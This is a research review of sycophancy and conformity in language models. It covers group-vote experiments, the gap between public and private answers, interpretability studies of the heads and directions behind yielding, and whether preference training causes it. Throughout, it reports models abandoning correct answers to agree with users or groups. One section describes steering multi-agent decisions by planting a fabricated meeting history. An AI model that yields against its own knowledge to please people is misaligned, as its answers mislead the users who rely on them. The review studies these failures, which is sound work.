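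### What the vote leaves open

Since there is no correct fruit, the experiment can't show that a model gives up something it knows in order to be accepted. Switching to the banana isn't sycophancy either, because it doesn't make the answer less accurate. The others' preferences are also a good reason to vote with them in a group decision about decoration. That reason applies equally to a secret ballot, so it doesn't explain the effect of names, but it means the model had little reason to keep its original choice.

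The preference also comes from a single line the researchers put in the prompt, not from the model. They did not measure how strongly that line made the model favor the apple before the others spoke, so the experiment has no equivalent of a confident answer.

The models may also have been imitating how people behave in scenes like the one in the prompt, which includes a name, colleagues, a ballot and a statement that everyone will see the vote. Such imitation would produce the same increase in yielding under a named ballot as a wish for approval would.

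*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which this problem is easier to see. Each of 100 scenarios had 20 simulated people discuss a norm, such as a return to the office, and gave 16 of them a private belief against it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents did not oppose the norm in public. Their instructions included the words "want to fit in and not be the difficult one", so many may just have been following them.

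YS then removed both that instruction and the suggestion that most people agreed with the norm, and the rates were still 52% to 92%. YS concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction rather than the instructions. However, the reduced prompt still gave each model a character with an assigned belief, and the scoring counted neutral statements as conformity, so a character who politely avoided the subject would have counted as conforming.

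Bito and colleagues do not discuss role-play, but their main concern would hold even if role-play fully explained the yielding, because models' votes affect a group decision whatever produced them. They also tested how easily someone could manipulate such a group by adding a record of past meetings in which other participants had backed one speaker's proposals. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more often. In three models, some of this influence carried over to another speaker who wore the same color of shirt, although in one model this effect reversed and two never conformed. Bito and colleagues warn that a few malicious users could steer a group's decision with small changes like these.

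This is a reasonable concern, especially since developers routinely assign roles to models that work in groups. It applies whether or not the models have a motive, so it isn't evidence either way about whether they have one. It is also uncertain whether a cue that changes a vote about fruit would change an answer about a drug dose.

### Public and private answers on factual questions

If models yield to please an audience, they should endorse a false claim more often in public than in private. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared public and private answers to factual questions. Ten copies of a model discussed a question for 16 rounds, and either one or three of them were instructed to keep arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other copies the question separately and kept their replies hidden from the group.

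With three attackers, the other copies gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns, averaged over six models and three datasets, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Copies that still gave the true answer in private publicly endorsed the false one in 2.3% of turns, which are the clearest cases of agreeing for show. They were much more likely to stay silent about the false claim or hedge than to endorse it, and they openly rejected it in only 61.9% of turns.

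These figures are evidence against approval as the main cause, but weaker evidence than the gap suggests. The two rates measure different things, because a model can contribute to a discussion without stating an answer but has to state one when asked directly. The attackers also started as a minority, and supporting a minority wouldn't obviously win the group's approval. The private question was asked with the recent discussion still in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the model's own answer instead of one based on its knowledge and the discussion, the copies kept 86.4% of their false answers, so they were not merely reporting what the group had said. But they may still have been treating it as evidence.

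*Phantom Consensus* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which models agree in a discussion but keep their own view in private. Nine models first decided privately and then saw ambiguous public comments from others, which could lead them to abandon private judgments that had been reliable. However, the public stage added both an audience and new comments, so it is hard to tell which changed the decision. Shapira and colleagues changed only the audience and found little difference.

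### Different directions inside the model

If approval and evidence work through separate mechanisms, the difference might be visible in a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. Bito and colleagues recorded this list in Llama 3.1 70B just before the model produced its vote.

At each layer, they subtracted the numbers for the secret ballot from those for the named one. The result, *u*, is the direction in which publicness moves the model's activity. They did the same for others who had and hadn't seen the room, which gives a second direction, *v*. They then compared the two using cosine similarity:

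cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. It was below zero up to about layer 25. From about layer 30, each direction changed little from one layer to the next, and in the last five layers the two quickly became more alike. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of influence differently at first, then uses the same final steps to produce the vote. They describe the analysis as ongoing.

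The early difference is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the two pairs of prompts contain different words. We would expect the pair about ballots to affect the model differently from the pair about wall color and lighting, even if a single mechanism then added up all the reasons for choosing the banana. The later similarity is no better evidence of a shared motive, since both changes push the model towards the same vote.

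A fairer comparison would use many wordings of each cue. If there are two motives, the directions for different approval cues should resemble each other more than they resemble the directions for evidence. Researchers could also remove the publicness direction while the model runs. If the named ballot then no longer had an effect but informed colleagues still had their usual one, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

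### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) intervened on models' internal activity, using questions with correct answers. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering and tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The standard for what a model "demonstrably knows" is unusually strict. The model had to answer correctly, then follow the correct answer when its letter was swapped with that of each of the three wrong options, and again when its text was swapped with each of theirs. If a guessing model had one chance in four on the first of these seven checks and one in two on each of the others, it would pass them all only about once in 256 attempts, so the screen removes most lucky guesses. But the screen depends only on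 which answer ranks higher, so a model could pass with a narrow lead each time.

Llama adopted at least one of the three wrong answers on 32.8% of the questions that passed when the user claimed to believe it. A single suggestion would succeed less often, because this figure counts a question if any of the three suggestions succeeded.

To find out how the opinion affects the answer, Chen and colleagues ran each affected question with and without the opinion. They then copied the activity of one part of the model from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the original answer. In Llama, the opinion began to have an effect at about layer 12 of 32, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17.

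Much of the effect came from a small number of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. In Llama, copying the output of four heads from the run without the opinion reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The effect was spread across more heads in the other models, and copying ten reduced the share to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Switching off a single head in Llama raised accuracy by as much as 44 percentage points when the prompt included a wrong opinion, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points.

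These heads do more than copy a repeated letter. In one version, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Eight of Llama's ten most influential heads stayed the same. None of the ten met the usual criteria for heads that copy earlier text, which counts against the simplest repetition account, at least in this model.

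When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, just four of the top ten heads were the same, and several of the new ones seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This may help explain Huang and Zhang's finding that the models that yielded most readily to a user's assertion were not the ones that yielded most readily to a dispute.

None of this separates approval from evidence, because a user's stated belief is both a claim about the answer and a sign of what the user would like to hear, and Chen and colleagues did not vary one without the other. Their results suggest that the heads carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, which a later step turns into an answer. The model could use such a pointer just as well to weigh the user's testimony as to please the user.

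Chen and colleagues found similar heads in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a prompt that stated a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. This makes it less likely that the mechanism exists only to please people. Seven of the ten strongest heads were also among the ten strongest in the instruction-tuned version, tested with the same wording. The heads that were strongest after tuning had more than twice the effect they had before, but part of that increase comes from selecting heads by their final strength. A line fitted through all the early heads gives an increase of about a third. Tuning could have strengthened a general trust in stated answers, a tendency to agree, or both.

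### A direction for giving in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, came closer to varying approval on factual questions. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 568 trivia questions. After the model answered, the user expressed plain doubt, claimed that an expert or source disagreed, expressed distress or disappointment, or appealed to what other people thought. Each kind of message had five wordings.

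Comparing disappointment with plain doubt gives a rough test of whether cues of approval affect yielding. Disappointment gives the model more reason to placate the user but no obvious extra reason to think its answer was wrong. The table counts the questions on which a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after one kind of message but not the other.

| Model | Only after disappointment | Only after plain doubt |
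|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 19 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, four of these differences were significant. Llama 8B yielded more to disappointment, as the approval account predicts, but the Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters yielded more to plain doubt. A general tendency to avoid upsetting the user should have made every model yield more to disappointment.

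The messages differed in more than approval, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some of the emotional wordings didn't ask the model to reconsider, and models often responded to the user's framing without committing to an answer. Aamir and Bin Adil did not count these replies as switches. Counting them reversed the result for Qwen 1.5B, but not for Qwen 7B or Llama 8B.

Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction in the residual stream that distinguished conversations where the model gave in from those where it held firm. They compared conversations about the same question so that the direction wouldn't just separate easy questions from hard ones. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random conversation where the model gave in above a random one where it held firm, so guessing would score 50%. They set 70% as the minimum for a usable direction. No model below 7 billion parameters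 reached that minimum. Qwen 7B scored 77.8%, Qwen 14B 72.0% and Llama 8B 71.0%.

Removing the direction from every layer of Qwen 7B lowered the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 17.8% to 13.0% (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points). In Llama 8B, the rate rose by 1.4 points, and the interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen 7B's. Aamir and Bin Adil also report no effect in Qwen 1.5B, whose direction had failed the 70% test, but the interval allows a reduction of up to 5.9 points. They did not test removal in Qwen 14B. The direction thus plays some part in yielding in one model, Qwen 7B, but almost three quarters of that model's switches remained after the removal.

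It is also a direction for giving in, whatever the reason. Each question had only one conversation for each kind of message, so every comparison between a switch and a refusal also compared two kinds of pressure. As a check, the researchers computed a separate direction for each kind of message, and all the pairs they could compare were positively related. This suggests that the main direction does not just detect the type of message. In Qwen 7B, however, the weakest relationships involved disappointment, which produced only 11 switches. A direct test would be to compute a direction using only messages that cite an expert, remove it, and see whether the model also yields less to a disappointed user.

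### Approval and confidence together

A limited search found no experiment that varies both cues of approval and a model's prior confidence. Bito and colleagues varied approval but used an assigned preference. Chen and colleagues and Aamir and Bin Adil began with correct answers but did not compare confident answers with uncertain ones. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* varied uncertainty but not the social stakes.

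Zhong and colleagues expect normative influence (conforming to gain approval) to grow with uncertainty, while the Vanderbilt team looks for it where uncertainty is zero. To help resolve this disagreement, researchers could take factual questions for which they know a model's answer probabilities, show the model the same wrong answers from the same participants, and change only whether those participants will see its reply.

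Switch rates would be a poor measure of an audience's effect, because the same shift in log-odds overturns far fewer confident answers than uncertain ones. If an audience added 1 to the log-odds of the group's answer, a 50% chance of giving that answer would rise to 73%, but a 0.25% chance would rise only to about 0.7%. A study that counted only switches would need about 4,000 trials with an audience and 4,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the probabilities directly would be much easier.

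In the fruit vote, the others had only an assigned preference to overcome, so even a weak effect of being watched could have changed a large share of the votes.

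## Whether training for human approval produces the yielding

Researchers who attribute yielding to training for human approval usually point to preference training, one of several stages in making a chatbot. Pretraining produces the base model, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example replies to instructions. Preference training comes next, and some developers add a final stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

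If preference training causes the yielding, base models should seldom give up confident answers, because nobody has yet rewarded them for agreeing. Yielding on confident answers should increase with training, mostly at the preference stage. The prediction is limited to confident answers because a base model could easily give up an uncertain one for other reasons.

### How raters could teach agreement

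The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. They also found that selecting replies that scored well on a model of those preferences could increase several kinds of sycophancy.

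*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how training could turn such a bias into behavior. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the original form of preference training.) According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

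P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that raters choose an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time. The difference in reward between the two answers is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. By Guo and colleagues' formula, training adds this difference, divided by the penalty weight β, to the log-odds of the agreeable answer. If β is 0.1, it adds about 2, enough to raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 88%. A slight bias in the ratings can therefore make the model much more likely to agree. If raters instead slightly prefer the correct answer, training should make the model agree less.

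Whether this happens in practice is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes the evidence for amplification as mostly observational, often without showing whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting findings on which training stage produces sycophancy. Blank and colleagues (2026) found that giving in to a challenge increases mainly during preference training, as the approval account predicts. However, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

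Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at every stage of their training. They measured how often each model gave up a correct math or medical answer when a user argued against it, how often it agreed with a user's opinion, and how often it protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the percentages.

| Test and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
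|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Correct answers, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
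| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy. In all three model families, the replies that raters or models had chosen scored higher on it than the rejected ones, so the small average change was not due to data that favored disagreement.

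Contrary to the prediction, all three base models gave up more correct answers than their fine-tuned versions did. But the test didn't compare answers held with equal confidence, and base models often produce malformed replies, which are hard to grade. The rate also didn't fall at every stage of training. SmolLM3's fell to 24.5% in an intermediate stage, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it. The largest later rise in the table, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the final stage, which rewards checkable answers.

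A defender of the approval account could argue that training for approval affects a model before its own preference training. Developers often do supervised fine-tuning on replies from other chatbots that have already had preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If this explanation is right, a model can learn approval-seeking behavior by imitation, and comparing its own training stages won't show where the behavior began.

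### Base and tuned models in front of a group

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning lowered conformity to a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer in all four model families. The reduction was large in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and smaller in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little before tuning. If training for approval were the main reason models follow a group, the tuned versions should have conformed more.

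The comparison has two weaknesses. Instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, and the two may have opposite effects. Zhu and colleagues also tested each version only on questions it had answered correctly on its own, so the base and tuned versions may have faced different questions.

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models on identical questions. The pairs came from a set of 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the true answer and a plausible false one. The researchers kept a question for a model only if the model preferred the true answer when nobody suggested otherwise and had answered correctly in at least one of 20 free attempts. The median was 19 correct attempts. The researchers then added a prompt that endorsed the false answer.

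Base models switched to the false answer 23.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for tuned models, so models gave up many correct answers even without training for approval. But in six of the 23 pairs, the tuned version was easier to sway at its weakest point. The models in five of those six pairs had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

Tuning reduced switching by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, and by 6.3 points when the false answer came from an expert, another person or the majority. This fits poorly with the approval account. Raters reward replies that please users, so tuning should have made models more responsive to users' beliefs, or at least reduced switching less for users' beliefs than for third parties' answers.

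### What certainty means after tuning

Tuned models might switch answers less often because pressure affects them less or because they are more confident in their answers. To distinguish these explanations, De Marez and colleagues measured the log-odds of the true answer against the false one and how much the added prompt shifted them.

Tuning increased the lead by a median of 10.75 and the push by 2.67. The leads of tuned models were also spread about 3.9 times as widely as those of base models, and relative to that spread, the push showed no detectable change. The tuned models therefore resisted better because they favored their answers more strongly, not because the pressure affected them less.

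Tuning can make a model favor its answers more strongly without making it much more accurate. Yao and colleagues found that tuning increased the lead of models' chosen options over the alternatives by a factor of two to 20, while accuracy on three of their four datasets changed by only a few points. After tuning, the median probability that models gave their chosen option was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the share of questions they answered correctly.

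This affects any study that uses entropy to decide whether a model is certain. A base model that gives one of two possible answers 90% of the time would produce that answer 100 times in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. If tuning multiplies the model's log-odds by 3.9, that answer's probability rises to 99.98%, and 100 identical answers become 98% likely. The entropy falls from 0.47 bits to almost zero, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

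Suppose that tuning multiplies both an answer's lead and the push against it by 3.9. In the base model, a push of 3 overturns an answer with a lead of 2.2. In the tuned model, a push of 11.7 overturns the same answer, which now has a lead of 8.6. A researcher would attribute the first switch to uncertainty and the second to sycophancy, even though the ratio of push to lead is the same. The Vanderbilt team could therefore be right that alignment training causes switching at zero entropy but wrong about how. Real models don't scale this evenly, since tuning reduced switching overall, but some of the yielding by models that seem certain could arise this way.

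### Comparing answers held equally firmly

Yao and colleagues allowed for this by comparing base and tuned models on answers with similar leads. They used 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They divided the multiple-choice questions each checkpoint answered correctly into fifths by how firmly it held each answer.

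When the suggestion came in the same prompt as the question, tuning changed how much it affected the model's answer but rarely changed which sources had more effect. A professor's suggestion already influenced base models more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The direction of the difference was the same in base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases, which covered ten such comparisons repeated for different models and datasets. Much of the effect didn't depend on anyone's credibility, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B.

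The result was different in conversation, where the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness, and almost none of those they held most firmly. Most released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of the most firmly held fifth.

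This yielding is nearly absent from base models, appears after tuning and extends to firm answers, so it matches the approval account's prediction more closely than any other result in these experiments. The timing fits less well. Tülu 3 yielded most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the yielding. In OLMo 2, yielding increased at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the tuned models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on all its firmest answers, and Qwen2.5 on about a quarter. Yao and colleagues argue that yielding as readily on firm answers as on loose ones is compliance rather than a response to evidence. That may be too strong, because a rate near 100% at every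 level of firmness shows that the reply's effect exceeded even the largest leads, and a model that greatly overestimates the user's knowledge would behave the same way.

The base models may also be less firm than they appear. A base model continues a text that contains its first answer, and it may repeat that answer because it doesn't treat the objection as a message to respond to. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to act on what users write. A model could learn from this to change its answer when questioned, even if no rater ever rewarded agreement.

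### Yielding from pretraining to release

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed yielding through 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. Checkpoints are hard to compare when their first answers differ, so Huang and Cai wrote the first answer themselves. In each conversation, the user describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers then filled in the model's reply, running every story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable".

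Next, the user states the opposite opinion, questions the answer without naming another, or writes a neutral line: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." The model then gives a second verdict. The neutral line shows how often a planted verdict would have fallen anyway. For a planted verdict r, the measure of yielding to an opposing opinion is

S = ½ Σ [flip(r, opposing) − flip(r, neutral)]

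where flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one, and the sum covers both planted verdicts.

At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned planted verdicts 46% of the time after the neutral control line and about 70% of the time after an opposing opinion (S = 0.24). A study without the control would have counted the full 70% as yielding.

Most of the models already yielded before supervised fine-tuning or preference training began. In OLMo 3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B better fits the usual explanation that yielding comes from fine-tuning and preference training, as its S was 0.10 in the base model, 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.30 on release. Between the base and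 released versions of 29 models, S changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

Huang and Cai repeated the test with 240 true or false factual claims on a smaller set of models. The table gives S for four base models and the versions developers built from them.

| Base model | S before tuning | S after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.12 (Tülu 3), 0.22 (Meta's own), 0.25 (Hermes 3) |
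| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.50 (Instruct), 0.68 (Think) |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.35 | 0.29 (Instruct), 0.33 (Think) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.13 (Tülu 3), 0.09 (Meta's own), 0.16 (Hermes 3) |

All five smaller tuned models yielded more than their base models, and all five larger ones yielded less. When Huang and Cai used each model's own chat format, the smaller models still yielded more after tuning, but some of the larger ones yielded more and others less. A reward for agreement might affect small models more because they know less, but if preference training generally made models yield more, the large models should have yielded more too.

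These figures don't directly test the prediction about confident answers, because a planted verdict may not be one the model would have given, and half of the planted verdicts on factual claims were false. S is also a difference between probabilities, so it can change just because tuning makes a model's answers more concentrated.

### What each stage adds

How much a model yields and where it yields turned out to develop differently. To study the second, Huang and Cai recorded how far pressure moved the model on each story. A simple comparison between checkpoints would mislead, because some verdicts fall easily even after the neutral line and would make any two checkpoints look alike. They therefore first predicted the released model's pattern from how an earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure, and then measured how much the prediction improved when they added its behavior under pressure:

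I = 1 − (error with both) / (error without the pressure data)

A value of 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure adds nothing to the prediction of the released model's response, and 1 means that it predicts that response perfectly. Across 29 models, the median for the base model was 0.03. The values were 0.39 to 0.89 for fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and 0.78 to 0.97 for checkpoints after preference training across the recipes that Huang and Cai followed. Later reinforcement learning usually changed little, though in OLMo 2 32B it produced most of the pattern.

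Preference training therefore often affects which questions a model yields on, even when it doesn't make the model yield more overall. Its contribution is hard to judge from the high values of *I* alone, because the checkpoint after preference training is usually close to the released model and would resemble it whatever the training had rewarded. The increase in *I* from the previous stage is more informative. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, *I* rose from 0.53 to 0.92 during preference training, but for the Think version it rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

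Models with the same base but different later training yielded on different questions. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of abandoning the planted verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's own version of the same Llama model. In predictions for Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint from after its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model that other developers had built from the same base removed 19%. The details of each developer's data seem to matter more than a general tendency to please learned from raters, which we might expect to produce more overlap between models.

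### A group in the prompt and a user in conversation

Following a group and agreeing with a user may have different causes. Most conformity experiments put the participants' answers in the same prompt as the question, and Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims placed there. In the Vanderbilt team's experiments, a user suggests another answer after the model has replied. Yao and colleagues found that tuning made models yield more in that setting. Instruction tuning could therefore have made models less likely to follow the groups in Zhu and colleagues' study and more likely to give in to a user who objects.

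However, these experiments differ in who applies the pressure and when, and timing may matter more. When Zhu and colleagues put a user's wrong suggestion in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama 3 agreed with it far less often than the base version did, as was also the case when the pressure came from a group. De Marez and colleagues also put the pressure in the prompt and found that tuning reduced switching whether the pressure came from a user or a third party.

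None of these studies compared how the base and tuned versions of a model respond when a group objects to their answers. If tuning increased yielding to the group as much as to a user, a general habit of revising answers after an objection would explain the increase. If tuning increased yielding more to the user, the one reading the reply, that would be better evidence that models had learned to seek approval.
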